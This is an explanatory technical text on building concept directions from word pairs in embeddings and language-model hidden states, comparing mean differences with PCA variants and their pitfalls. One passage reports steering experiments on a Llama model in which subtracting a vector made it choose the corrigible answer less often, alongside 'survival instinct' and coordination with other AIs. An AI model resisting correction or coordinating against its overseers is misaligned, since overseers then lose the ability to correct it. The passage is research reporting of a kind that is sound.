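An and colleagues also tested how much the choice of words matters for sentiment. They paired each of ten positive words with each of ten negative ones and built a direction from each of the 100 pairs. They scored each direction by its AUC, the percent chance that a random positive word scores higher than a random negative one. *Good*–*bad* was the best at 92.4, slightly above the 92.2 they report for their method with all twenty words. *Happy*–*evil* was the worst at 67.2, and the average was 78.2.

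*Happy* describes a mood and *evil* a moral character, so they are not opposites. Most of the 100 combinations are mismatched in this way, so the low average partly reflects bad pairs. It also suggests that a well-matched pair can work better than a long list. When An and colleagues instead took the most extreme words from two published sentiment lexicons, they got only 77.8 and 67.5.

They addressed this by adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word to its pole and averaging them. This raised the average AUC from 78.2 to 80.6 and brought the worst case above 71. But a word's nearest neighbours can include its opposite, as well as words related to the wrong sense. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) gives the example of a direction from *green* to *experienced*, where *green* is meant as "inexperienced"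 but its neighbours include *red*.

Lucy and colleagues instead filled out their poles from WordNet, which lists synonyms and similar words by sense. With GloVe vectors they got 723 directions, averaging nearly ten adjectives per pole. They then left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the direction and checked whether the missing word fell on its own side. In 503 of the 723 directions, the left-out words at both poles did so on average. The worst failures included *east*–*west* and *left*–*right*. Two words can therefore be opposites in a dictionary even if the vectors contain no usable direction between them.

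Another option is to combine word pairs with human ratings of where other words fall on the scale. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tested this in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* for size, danger, formality and complexity. They found a marked improvement, especially where the pairs alone had done badly. Collecting ratings takes more work, but it is probably worth considering for a vague concept with no obvious opposites.

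### Names instead of opposites

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, built a gender direction from two groups of names, without matching each name to an opposite. They took ten common male names (including *John*) and ten common female names (including *Victoria*), leaving out ambiguous names such as *Hope*. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to length 1.

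In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the inner product of this direction with one built from gendered word pairs was 0.809, which is an angle of about 36 degrees. That is very close for 300 dimensions, where two random directions would be nearly perpendicular, but the direction may still capture a good deal besides gender.

Some of the rest is probably age, race and nationality, because names hint at all three. Dev and Phillips used this to build an age direction, comparing names from the early 1900s, such as *Horace* and *Ruth*, with recent ones, such as *Ethan* and *Taylor*. They also compared Hispanic names with European-American ones, which gave a direction with *latino*, *hispanic*, *drugs* and *illegal* near one end. The first two words suggest that the direction captures ethnicity, and the last two suggest that it also captures prejudice in the corpus.

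Names are useful where a concept has no antonyms, but the lists need to be balanced for other traits. Pairing the names of elderly women with those of young men would give a direction for age as much as for gender. There is also reason to expect worse results for race than for gender, whichever words are used. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared embeddings with surveys on seventeen dimensions of social meaning and found that embeddings matched people's beliefs much better for gender than for race. Success with *she*–*he* is therefore weak evidence that a similar list will work for another concept.

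### Where published lists come from

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Many of the papers combined several sources. Seven took words from the corpus under study, seven reused lists from earlier work on bias, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five chose words by hand. Others used dictionaries, crowdworkers or government records such as the census. Some gave no reason for their choices.

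Several lists contained what the researchers wanted to measure. A list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so any test of whether housework is associated with women would partly compare women with themselves. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*. Two lists of twenty surnames based on census data, one "Black" and one "white", differed in only one name (*Howard* in the first, *Nelson* in the second), so no direction could separate them.

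Lists for the same concept can also give different answers. Antoniak and Mimno measured how similar six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words, first in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels and then in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography. The lists roughly agreed for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so a researcher's conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively would depend on the list. Some disagreement was to be expected because one list consisted of stereotypically female occupations, such as *nanny* and *receptionist*, but the other five were all meant to contain words that are female by definition.

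Even a good list of word pairs can pick up associations specific to the corpus. Antoniak and Mimno applied the ten gender pairs to vectors trained on about eleven weeks of *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. The words *herself*, *she* and *pregnant* were near the female end of the resulting direction. The male end had *himself* and *his*, but also *baseball*, *pitching* and *Syndergaard* (the name of a New York Mets pitcher), because much of the difference between men and women in that corpus came from coverage of the baseball season.

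### Shuffling the pairs

The shuffled-pair control keeps the same words but pairs them at random, to show how much of a result comes from the pairing. Antoniak and Mimno used it to test how much of the variation in the pairs the top principal component explains. With the ten original gender pairs, one component clearly dominated, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had found. After shuffling, no component dominated, and the words at the two ends of the top component no longer divided neatly into female and male.

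The shuffled list shows why. It pairs *herself* with *man*, *daughter* with *he* and *she* with *boy*. These words differ in gender, but also in age and part of speech. Such differences cancel in *she* − *he*, but they may well outweigh gender in *daughter* − *he*.

For words about social class, the shuffled pairs instead had the stronger top component. The original list included *rich*–*poor*, *expensive*–*inexpensive* and *luxury*–*cheap*. Antoniak and Mimno do not explain the reversal. A possible reason is that four of the eight shuffled pairs set a word for people against a word for goods: *luxury*–*poorest*, *affluent*–*cheap*, *richest*–*inexpensive* and *expensive*–*poor*. Principal components ignore the sign of a difference, so these four pairs reinforce one another even though two put goods first and two put people first. The top component may then have more to do with people and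 goods than with wealth and poverty. If so, a strong top component shows that the pairs have something in common, but it may not be the intended concept.

Shuffling the pairs made no significant difference for lists of names, and Dev and Phillips likewise got a dominant component from randomly paired male and female names. This makes sense because names are all the same kind of word, so pairing them has few other differences to cancel. Shuffling cannot test a direction built from the plain average of the differences, since that average is the same however the words are paired.

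Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, developed a more careful version of the control. They begin with a problem that affects any two groups of words. Suppose country names lie in one region of the space and capital cities in another. Then *Paris* − *France* and *Beijing* − *China* will point in similar directions, but so will *Beijing* − *France* and *Paris* − *China*. The similarity shows that countries differ from cities, but not that the vectors encode which city belongs to which country.

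To separate the two, they compute the cosine between every two differences in a list and compare these values with those from 50 shuffled versions that contain no true pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine from the true list is higher than one from a shuffled list, so 0.5 means the pairing adds nothing. (Antoniak and Mimno's shuffle left two of the ten gender pairs intact, *mother*–*father* and *female*–*male*, which would have made its effect look smaller.) Several standard embeddings passed this test on a collection of forty relations, although the separation between groups may account for part of their success on ordinary analogies.

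Someone building a concept direction may not need the stronger property. Scoring words for temperature requires only that hot words lie on one side and cold words on the other, not that *cold* can be recovered from *hot*. But pairing the words still helps cancel other differences between the two groups, and a low consistency score suggests that those differences are not canceling.

### How far apart the poles should be

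Antoniak and Mimno also generated lists, each made of a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, and paired them up. They measured the similarity of two lists by the cosine between their average vectors. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, the top component tended to explain a smaller share of the variation when the two lists were more similar (a correlation of −0.67).

Much of this follows from geometry. Let m be the difference between the two lists' averages. Each pair difference is then m plus some deviation. If the deviations scatter evenly in many directions, the top component lies close to m, and its share of the variation is roughly

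‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

where s² is the average squared length of the deviations. With ‖m‖² = 1 and s² = 1, the share is a half. If the lists are closer together, with ‖m‖² = 0.25, it falls to a fifth. This would happen with any two groups of words, and the artificial lists were not opposites at all. One compared *shop*, *restaurant* and *kitchen* with *sports*, *soccer* and *football*.

Choosing words that are further apart just to get a stronger component would therefore be a mistake. Antoniak and Mimno compare two published attempts at a racial direction. One used first names, and the other used roles, with *slave*, *criminal* and *homeless* on one side and *manager*, *executive* and *farmer* on the other. The roles were less similar than the names and explained more variation, but they define a stereotype about race. Close opposites give a weaker component that is more likely to capture the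 intended concept.

van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated these experiments. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper's description and from emails with Antoniak. They confirmed that shuffling can change the results greatly and that it sometimes produces a stronger component. In their version, the shuffled gender direction had *his*, *himself* and *its* at one end and *mother*, *husband* and *boyfriend* at the other, which looks more like pronouns against family words than men against women.

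The link between similarity and explained variation replicated less well. Van der Togt and colleagues found it again in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* vectors, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the two sets of book reviews. One possible reason is that the formula above assumes about the same scatter for all lists, which may not be true in every corpus. The value of −0.67 comes from one corpus and should not be treated as general.

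### Word frequency

In theory, a word's frequency should hardly affect a pair difference. The difference depends on what share of each word's neighbours are *school* or *football*, and doubling every sentence that contains *boy* doesn't change those shares for *boy*.

In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) doubled the sentences with *boy* in a billion-word corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the *boy*–*girl* difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man*–*woman*, and its cosines with the other gender differences also changed more than the other cosines did. Doubling the sentences with *daughter* had the same effect. These changes are modest, and some may be noise from retraining, but the doubling added no new information about boys. They propose removing a component related to frequency from all the vectors before looking for the gender direction.

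The frequency of the words being scored also affects their scores. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that skip-gram and GloVe vectors tend to show a male bias for frequent words, and GloVe a female bias for rare ones. The pattern remained after they shuffled all the words in the corpus at random, which destroys any real association with gender. A rare occupation could therefore look female just because it is rare.

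Pairs whose words are about equally frequent should reduce the problem, but they can be hard to find. People write *happy* much more often than *unhappy*, and many other words are also more common than their negative counterparts. When the frequencies within a pair can't be matched, the next best option is to vary which pole has the more frequent word from pair to pair.

### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun has a gender, even nouns for things that have no sex, such as the feminine Spanish noun *agua* (water). Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so feminine nouns share many neighbouring words with one another and with words for women. A direction built from *mujer*–*hombre* (woman–man) and similar pairs will therefore capture grammatical gender as well as meaning.

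Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, separated the two by building a second direction. They took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and used linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. It predicted the grammatical gender of unseen nouns with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French. The cosine between this direction, g_gram, and the direction from the definitional pairs, g_pairs, was 0.389. They then subtracted the overlap:

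g_sem = g_pairs − (g_pairs · g_gram) g_gram

The resulting direction is perpendicular to the grammatical direction. In Spanish, most nouns for objects such as maps and spoons then fell near zero, while the masculine and feminine forms of occupations stayed on opposite sides of zero.

The same subtraction works for any confound that has its own direction, such as pleasantness in the kindness example, but it can also remove part of the intended concept. *Mujer* is feminine in both grammar and meaning, so subtracting the grammatical part also removes some of the gender meaning that the pairs correctly captured. The larger the cosine between the two directions, the more is lost. At a cosine of 0.389, the subtraction removes about 15% of the squared length, which seems tolerable.

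### What two poles leave out

A direction with *she* at one end and *he* at the other represents gender as a line between two extremes. Antoniak and Mimno object that lists of such word pairs can distort the data and entrench the categories they assume. They add that researchers sometimes simplify this way to measure biases that would otherwise go unexamined.

The objection is also technical, because the score cannot distinguish a word for a gender other than the two poles from a word that has nothing to do with gender. A word for a non-binary person and the word *spoon* would probably both score near zero. Choosing different pairs cannot fix this, because the result is still a single number. Making the distinction would require more than one direction, or a separate measure of whether a word concerns gender.

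Two poles are enough to find out whether a corpus associates nursing with women more than with men, but not to describe how it represents gender in general. It is therefore more accurate to call the result a female–male direction than a gender direction, and the same care makes sense for other concepts. For example, a direction from *kind* to *cruel* cannot distinguish indifference from a mixture of kindness and cruelty. A neutral word is also sometimes a better contrast to *kind* than *cruel* is.

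### A checklist for a pair list

1. Write down what the direction should measure, and which related properties it should ignore, before looking for words.
2. Match the two words of each pair in part of speech, grammatical form and style, and avoid words with a second common sense.
3. Look for anything else that separates the poles in every pair, such as pleasantness or age, and add pairs that break the pattern.
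4. Count how often each word occurs in the corpus. Drop the rare ones, and don't let one pole have all the frequent words.
5. Remove any word that belongs to the association under test, such as *mom* from a list for housework.
6. Build the direction again from a different list for the same concept. If the conclusions change, the first list was responsible for them.
7. When using principal components, compare the result with many random pairings that contain no true pairs, and read the words at both ends.
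8. Publish the full list, with the source of the words and the reason for choosing them.

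## Combining the pairs into one direction

Ten word pairs give ten differences, no two quite parallel, but a concept direction is a single unit vector. People usually get one by picking the best pair, averaging the differences or taking the top principal component. These methods often give similar directions. When they differ, the cause can be a detail that papers mention only in passing. For example, the software subtracts a mean before running PCA, and the wrong choice of mean removes the concept and leaves the noise.

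### One pair or the average

Write dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ for the difference of pair i, with all the a words at the same pole. A direction from one pair is its difference rescaled to length 1:

g = d₁ / ‖d₁‖

The mean difference uses all n pairs:

m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,  g = m / ‖m‖

The simple model used earlier for the gender pairs, with a shared part of length α and a peculiar part of length ρ, shows how much averaging helps. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. The peculiar parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their average has a length of only ρ/√n. The cosine between the mean difference and the true concept direction is then

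α / √(α² + ρ²/n)

If the two parts are equally long, a single pair is 45 degrees off. Averaging four pairs reduces the error to 27 degrees, ten to 18 and a hundred to 6, so most of the improvement comes from the first few pairs. Averaging only works if the peculiar parts are unrelated, unlike the flattery in the kindness pairs.

A single pair can be enough if it is unusually clean, as *good*–*bad* was for sentiment, but you cannot tell from the pair alone whether it is clean.

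Responsibly, a Python library for measuring bias in word embeddings, includes a variant of the mean. It adds up the word vectors at each pole, rescales both sums to length 1 and subtracts one from the other. Similar vectors have a longer sum than dissimilar ones, so without the rescaling, the pole whose words are more alike would count for more. For well-matched pairs, the variant and the ordinary mean should give nearly the same direction.

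### Two versions of the 2016 method

Bolukbasi and colleagues used PCA, but their paper describes the procedure in two ways. In the prose, they compute the principal components of the ten difference vectors. In the formal algorithm, they subtract each pair's midpoint, μᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2, from both of its word vectors and run PCA on the results. A comment in the source code of the Responsibly library describes the prose version as a mistake and links to the original program. WEFE, another library that implements the 2016 method, also subtracts the midpoints.

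The two descriptions sound equivalent, and they nearly are. Subtracting the midpoint gives

aᵢ − μᵢ = dᵢ/2  and  bᵢ − μᵢ = −dᵢ/2

So each pair contributes half of its difference twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These points have a mean of zero, so it makes no difference that PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean. The top component is the unit vector g that maximises

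(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · dₙ)²

Now suppose someone follows the prose and passes the ten differences, all with the same sign, to a standard PCA program. The program subtracts their mean m from each one, and maximises

(g · (d₁ − m))² + … + (g · (dₙ − m))² = (g · d₁)² + … + (g · dₙ)² − n(g · m)²

The only change is the last term, but it is a large one because it penalises a direction for lining up with the mean difference, our best simple estimate of the concept. Midpoint-centred PCA finds what the pairs have in common, but subtracting the mean makes PCA find how they differ from one another.

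In an invented example, three pairs have the differences (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0), where the first entry is the concept and the second is noise. Their mean is (1, 0), the concept direction. For midpoint-centred PCA, the squares of the first entries add up to 3, those of the second entries add up to 0.5, and the products of the two entries cancel. The top component is therefore also (1, 0), with 3/3.5, or 86%, of the variation. Mean-subtracted PCA first subtracts the mean from each difference, which leaves (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (0, 0). Its top component is therefore (0, 1), the noise direction, with 100% of the remaining variation.

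Following the prose gives the same direction as the algorithm if PCA runs on the differences without subtracting their mean, so calling the prose a mistake is a little harsh. But standard software subtracts the mean automatically, and someone who relies on the prose may never notice.

One advantage of PCA over averaging differences is that it can handle concepts with more than two poles. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their algorithm for sets of words rather than pairs so that it could also handle racial and religious bias. A set of three religions has no single difference to average, but the algorithm can still subtract the set's mean from each word and keep several components instead of one.

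### One long difference

Midpoint centring can give the wrong direction when the words in a badly chosen pair differ a lot, but not in the intended concept. For example, such a pair might add a fourth difference, (0, 3), to the three above. The squares of the first entries still add up to 3, but those of the second entries now add up to 9.5, so the top component flips to (0, 1), although three of the four pairs agree on (1, 0). The mean becomes (0.75, 0.75), which is 45 degrees from (1, 0).

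PCA reacts so strongly because it squares the projections, so a difference three times as long counts nine times as much. Rescaling every difference to length 1 before combining them gives each pair the same weight:

| Differences | Direction of the mean | Midpoint-centred PCA | Mean-subtracted PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | (1, 0) | (1, 0), 86% | (0, 1), 100% |
| With (0, 3) added | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1), 76% | (−0.30, 0.95), 99% |
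| All four, rescaled to length 1 | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0), 65% | (−0.58, 0.82), 91% |

Each percentage is the top component's share of the variation. Rescaling fully restores midpoint-centred PCA and brings the mean to within 20 degrees of the concept direction, but it doesn't fix mean-subtracted PCA.

The differences between real word pairs also vary in length, even when all the word vectors have length 1. If two words have a cosine of 0.8, the squared length of their difference is 0.4. If the cosine is 0.3, it is 1.4. Without rescaling, the second pair would count three and a half times as much in PCA. It is probably also less trustworthy, because words that are less alike tend to differ in ways other than the one we care about.

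But rescaling also magnifies very short differences, which may be mostly noise. If two words are so similar that their vectors differ mostly because of chance patterns in the corpus, it is better to drop the pair than to rescale it.

Researchers have also applied this idea to language models. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) introduces SAND, a method that rescales the differences between hidden states before adding them.

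The mean and midpoint-centred PCA also react differently to noise that changes sign. Consider the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). The second entries cancel in the mean, which is (1, 0). In PCA they add up, because variation depends on their squares, and the top component is (0, 1) with 80% of the variation. Rescaling doesn't help here because both differences already have the same length.

Balancing a word list, for example by varying which pole has the more frequent word, makes the effect of frequency cancel in the mean. In PCA, balancing stops frequency from mixing with the concept, but frequency then forms its own component, which will be the top one if it is larger than the concept's. So if the poles are known and the list is balanced, the mean of the rescaled differences seems the better default. The midpoint-centred component is still worth computing to check its cosine with the mean.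 If the two directions clearly differ, some pairs probably share a large difference unrelated to the concept.

### How much the top component explains

For the ten gender pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled each difference to length 1 and found that one component explained most of the variation, much more than any other. For comparison, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, found their components and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. For the random vectors, the share of variation explained declined gradually from one component to the next.

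Random vectors in 300 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the principal components of ten such vectors should have nearly equal shares of the variation. A rough calculation puts the largest share at about 13% and the smallest at about 7%. The comparison with random vectors is necessary because the first component always has the largest share, which is above 10% even for noise.

The simple model shows what a larger share means. If c is the cosine between any two of the n rescaled differences, the top component of midpoint-centred PCA has a share of

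c + (1 − c)/n

and the others have (1 − c)/n each. With ten pairs and a cosine of 0.5, that is 55% for the top component and 5% for each of the rest. For the top component to explain more than half, the differences need a cosine of at least 0.44. That is a substantial amount of agreement, but it is still compatible with angles of more than 60 degrees between the pairs.

Subtracting the mean of the same-signed differences before PCA would have removed the part they share. In the model, that leaves nine equal components with 11% of the variance each, which looks more like the random vectors than like the gender pairs. The dominant component in the published result therefore suggests that Bolukbasi and colleagues did not subtract this mean, even though the paper's wording seems to say they did.

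A dominant component shows that the pairs have more in common than random vectors do. But random vectors are a less strict comparison than shuffled pairs, and the pairs may share something other than the concept. A single bad pair can also give the top component a high share of the variation. In the example with the long difference, the top component accounted for 76% of the variation, and almost all of that came from one pair.

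The number of pairs also matters, because with n pairs the top component's share of the variation can never be below 1/n. For example, Responsibly returns a direction only if the top component explains at least half of the variation. Ten pairs can fail this test, but two pairs always pass, because the larger of two components explains at least half. A share of 60% is also less impressive from three pairs than from twenty.

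A concept can have more than one dimension even when one component dominates. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their algorithms so that the gender subspace can have several dimensions. If the second component also separates female words from male ones, a single direction will miss part of the gender information.

### Which end is which

The mean difference always points from the b words to the a words, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Adding a pair or updating the software can move *she* from the positive end to the negative end, which reverses every score unless someone checks the sign and corrects it.

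In Responsibly, the user names a word for each end, such as *she* and *he*. If the difference between the two words' vectors has a negative cosine with the component, the program flips the component. This usually works, but the sign then depends on one pair.

EasySteer, a system for steering language models by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), averages the projections of all the positive examples and of all the negative ones, and flips the component if the positive average is lower. For paired data, the positive average minus the negative average is exactly g · m, so this rule makes the component point the same way as the mean difference.

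The size of g · m is also useful, because a component that captures the concept should have a cosine with the mean difference that is far from zero. In the three-pair example, mean-subtracted PCA gives (0, 1), and its inner product with the mean (1, 0) is exactly zero. No rule can choose the right sign, because neither end has more of the concept. With real data, the inner product would be slightly above or below zero, and the program would pick a sign without warning. Printing the cosine takes one line of code and would reveal the problem.

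### The PCA step in Representation Engineering

The same choice comes up with hidden states. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) popularised a method called linear artificial tomography, or LAT. The method runs a language model on a set of texts, takes hidden states at a chosen layer, subtracts them in pairs and uses the top principal component of the differences as the direction. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

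Zou and colleagues distinguish two cases, the first of which is a behaviour such as honesty, which they call a function. They give the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play a dishonest one. The difference between the two hidden states always runs from dishonest to honest, so subtracting the mean can remove the direction that the differences share. But their formula multiplies the i-th difference by (−1)ⁱ, which reverses the sign of every second difference.

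This factor solves most of the problem. If the differences all share a part, half of them now have it with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, so it averages to zero and subtracting the mean doesn't remove it. The factor helps even with only three differences. Flipping the second one in the example gives (1, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0), and ordinary PCA then returns (0.99, −0.13), within 8 degrees of the right answer.

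The other case is a property of a text, such as how happy a scenario is. Zou and colleagues ask the model to consider the amount of happiness in each scenario, then take the hidden state of the last token. They pair the scenarios at random, subtract one hidden state from the other, and rescale each difference to length 1. The random order puts the happier scenario first about half the time, so they don't need to alternate signs deliberately. They use labels only afterwards, to choose the direction's sign.

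Random orders don't always balance, though. If a fraction p of the differences run one way and the rest run the other, subtracting the mean leaves 4p(1 − p) of the squared length of the shared part. That is 100% at p = 0.5, 84% at 0.7, 36% at 0.9, and 0% at 1. So a moderate imbalance does little harm, but with only five pairs, there is a one in sixteen chance that all the differences run the same way.

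Small samples cause other problems. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs on question-answering benchmarks did much worse than average. They attribute this to random samples in which the texts also differed in some superficial way, which the top component then captured. This is to be expected with only a handful of examples and thousands of dimensions.

The code leaves more to the user than the formula does. Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted the program from *Representation Engineering* for another project. Its PCA function subtracts the mean of its inputs, finds the components and then sets their signs from the labels. It never flips the sign of an input, so any alternation has to happen earlier, when the program assembles the pairs. If all the differences passed to the function are taken in the same order, subtracting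 the mean removes the part they share.

Some people do use same-signed differences. In the blog post *representation engineering*, vgel, the developer of the library repeng, pairs prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", each followed by a variety of short endings. The recipe subtracts the sad hidden state from the happy one in every pair and runs PCA on the differences, which vgel reports "seemed to work well".

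The example above assumed that the shared part has the same size in every pair. Suppose its size varies, as in (1, 0.1), (2, −0.1) and (3, 0). After subtracting the mean, the first entries are −1, 0 and 1, and the top component is close to (1, 0). Mean-subtracted PCA can therefore find the concept if some pairs express it much more strongly than others. A happy persona probably affects the hidden state more after some endings than after others. But the method then fails when the pairs express the concept consistently, which is when it should work best.

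A developer found a clear case of failure. For a direction about oceans, bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and changed only the negative one. If p is the hidden state for the fixed prompt and nᵢ are those for the others, with mean n̄, then subtracting the mean difference gives

(p − nᵢ) − (p − n̄) = n̄ − nᵢ

The ocean prompt has dropped out, so the result should be the top component of the negative prompts. As expected, the absolute cosine between the result and that component was 1.000 at every layer. When bamdad split the data in half, the directions from the two halves had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, versus about 0.98 for the mean difference.

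The same post describes a smaller problem. For vectors with more than 500 dimensions, repeng's settings led the PCA software to use a randomised approximation without a fixed seed, so the same data gave a different direction each time. This hardly mattered for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between directions from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Using an exact solver removes this variation.

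Subtracting the mean is sometimes right. An Alignment Forum post, *contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast*, links the 2016 gender direction to work by Burns and colleagues, who also used the top principal component of differences between paired prompts, in their case to find a direction for truth. Suppose each pair consists of a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The differences then share only the contrast between "yes" and "no". The true answer is "yes" in some pairs and "no" in others, so truth changes sign from pair to pair, and subtracting the mean removes the shared contrast in wording but keeps the difference in truth. The mean should stay in when the concept has the same sign in every pair, as it does for antonym pairs in a fixed order.

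### The case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that the mean difference is the best vector for steering. They look for the one vector v that, when added to the hidden state of each negative example, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. The measure of closeness is the average squared error, which splits into two parts:

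average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The first part doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero when v = m. So the mean difference m is optimal for any set of pairs.

The proof is correct, but it is essentially the familiar fact that the mean minimises squared error, so its importance depends on whether squared error is the right goal. Midpoint-centred PCA is optimal for a slightly different goal, minimising the average of ‖dᵢ − sᵢg‖², where each pair has its own multiplier sᵢ, which can be negative. Steering normally adds the same vector every time, so Im and Li's goal matches it more closely. But neither goal measures what the model goes on to write or whether a word outside the list gets a sensible score.

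Im and Li also consider an ideal case in which every positive hidden state equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*. The mean difference then recovers v*. They point out that PCA on the differences finds no direction here, because the differences are identical and so have no variation. This is true of the formula they attribute to *Representation Engineering*, which has no alternating signs. If the signs alternate, half of the differences are v* and half are −v*, and PCA recovers the direction, as it does with midpoint centring. The criticism therefore applies to recipes like repeng's, but not to the method that Zou and colleagues wrote down.

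Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 and gave it questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the steered model chose that answer.

| Target behaviour | Mean difference | PCA on differences |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 | 68 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 |
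| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 64 | 48 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 |

The mean difference worked best every time, including when Im and Li subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviour. With the mean difference subtracted, the model chose the corrigible answer 16% of the time, compared with 48% for PCA.

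Some of this gap may be due to the vectors' lengths rather than their directions. The PCA vectors had length 1, while the mean difference kept its natural length. Im and Li tuned a multiplier for each method, but only between 0.5 and 3. If the mean difference was much longer than 3, no multiplier in that range could have made up for the gap in length. The results suggest that the PCA vectors were too short to have much effect. PCA on the differences and PCA on the hidden states are different methods, yet the average probability of the target answer differed by less than half a percentage point between them on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, adding the vector from the hidden states gave an average probability of 63.9%, and subtracting it gave 63.1%.

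But length can't be the whole explanation. When Im and Li plotted the hidden states for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples separated along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, so making that vector longer would not have helped. Mean subtraction would also produce this near-perpendicular pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence against PCA on same-signed differences, but weaker evidence about how much worse it is, and little evidence about midpoint-centred PCA.

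The mean difference did less well when the model wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated. It had the largest effect on four of the seven behaviours, and a direction from a trained classifier had the largest effect on the other three. Adding the mean difference also often made the target answer less likely on questions where the model already favoured it, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. A likely reason is that the proof only covers moves from negative examples to positive ones, so adding the mean difference to a hidden state already on the positive side may push it too far.

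### Other comparisons

Zou and colleagues compared all three kinds of direction on one task, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant. For the single-pair direction, they took the difference between the hidden states for *Love* and *Hate*. They tested whether they could use each direction to tell the scenarios apart, whether adding it made the model's continuations more positive, and whether removing it lowered accuracy.

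The *Love*–*Hate* direction did well on the first two tests, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, possibly because a single pair covers only part of the concept and the model can still use the rest. PCA had a clear effect on all three tests, and the mean difference between the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios did best overall. The PCA in this comparison ran on the scenarios' own hidden states, not on differences. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a forum post on the same kind of data, lists PCA on the scenarios and PCA on the differences as separate methods.

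PCA sometimes works better than the mean difference. Xu and colleagues tried to make two models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.6% without steering, 56.8% with the mean difference and 62.7% with PCA. For the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the mean difference scored slightly higher than PCA, 60.1% against 59.2%. The mean difference also did slightly better for both models when they generated their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

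EasySteer includes both versions of PCA. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint, and "Diff PCA" runs directly on the differences. The published results list the method only as "PCA", so the good score for Llama could come from either. If it came from Center PCA, it doesn't conflict with Im and Li, who tested a different method. Anyone who publishes a PCA direction should therefore state which points went into the calculation, whether the program subtracted their mean, whether the differences all had the same length, and how they chose the sign.

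## Checking that the direction measures the concept

Even a bad list of word pairs yields a direction, so the calculation alone cannot show that the direction measures the concept. Researchers mainly use four checks. They test whether the direction works on pairs left out of the calculation, whether its scores match human ratings, whether another embedding gives similar scores, and whether a different set of pairs gives similar scores. Each check addresses a possibility that the earlier ones leave open, but all four can miss a property that every pair shares.

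### Leaving pairs out

The simplest check is to leave out one pair, rebuild the direction g from the others, and see whether g · (a − b) is positive for the missing pair. A random direction would pass half the time, so three or four passes mean little. The check is worth running even on dictionary opposites, because about 30% of Lucy and colleagues' directions failed it.

The pair left out must not share words with the pairs that remain. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) built a size direction from *large*, *big* and *huge* at one pole and *small*, *little* and *tiny* at the other, and averaged all nine differences between them. Across their scales, the cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight was 0.533. Much of that agreement could come from shared words, because each difference has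 a word in common with four of the others. Six unrelated words with perpendicular vectors would give a cosine of 4/√88, or 0.43.

If a pair left out when building the direction passes the test, the pairs have something in common that extends beyond the words used to build it, but that may not be the intended concept. For example, if the kind word in every pair is also the more flattering one, the left-out pair may pass because the direction measures flattery rather than kindness.

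### Comparing scores with human ratings

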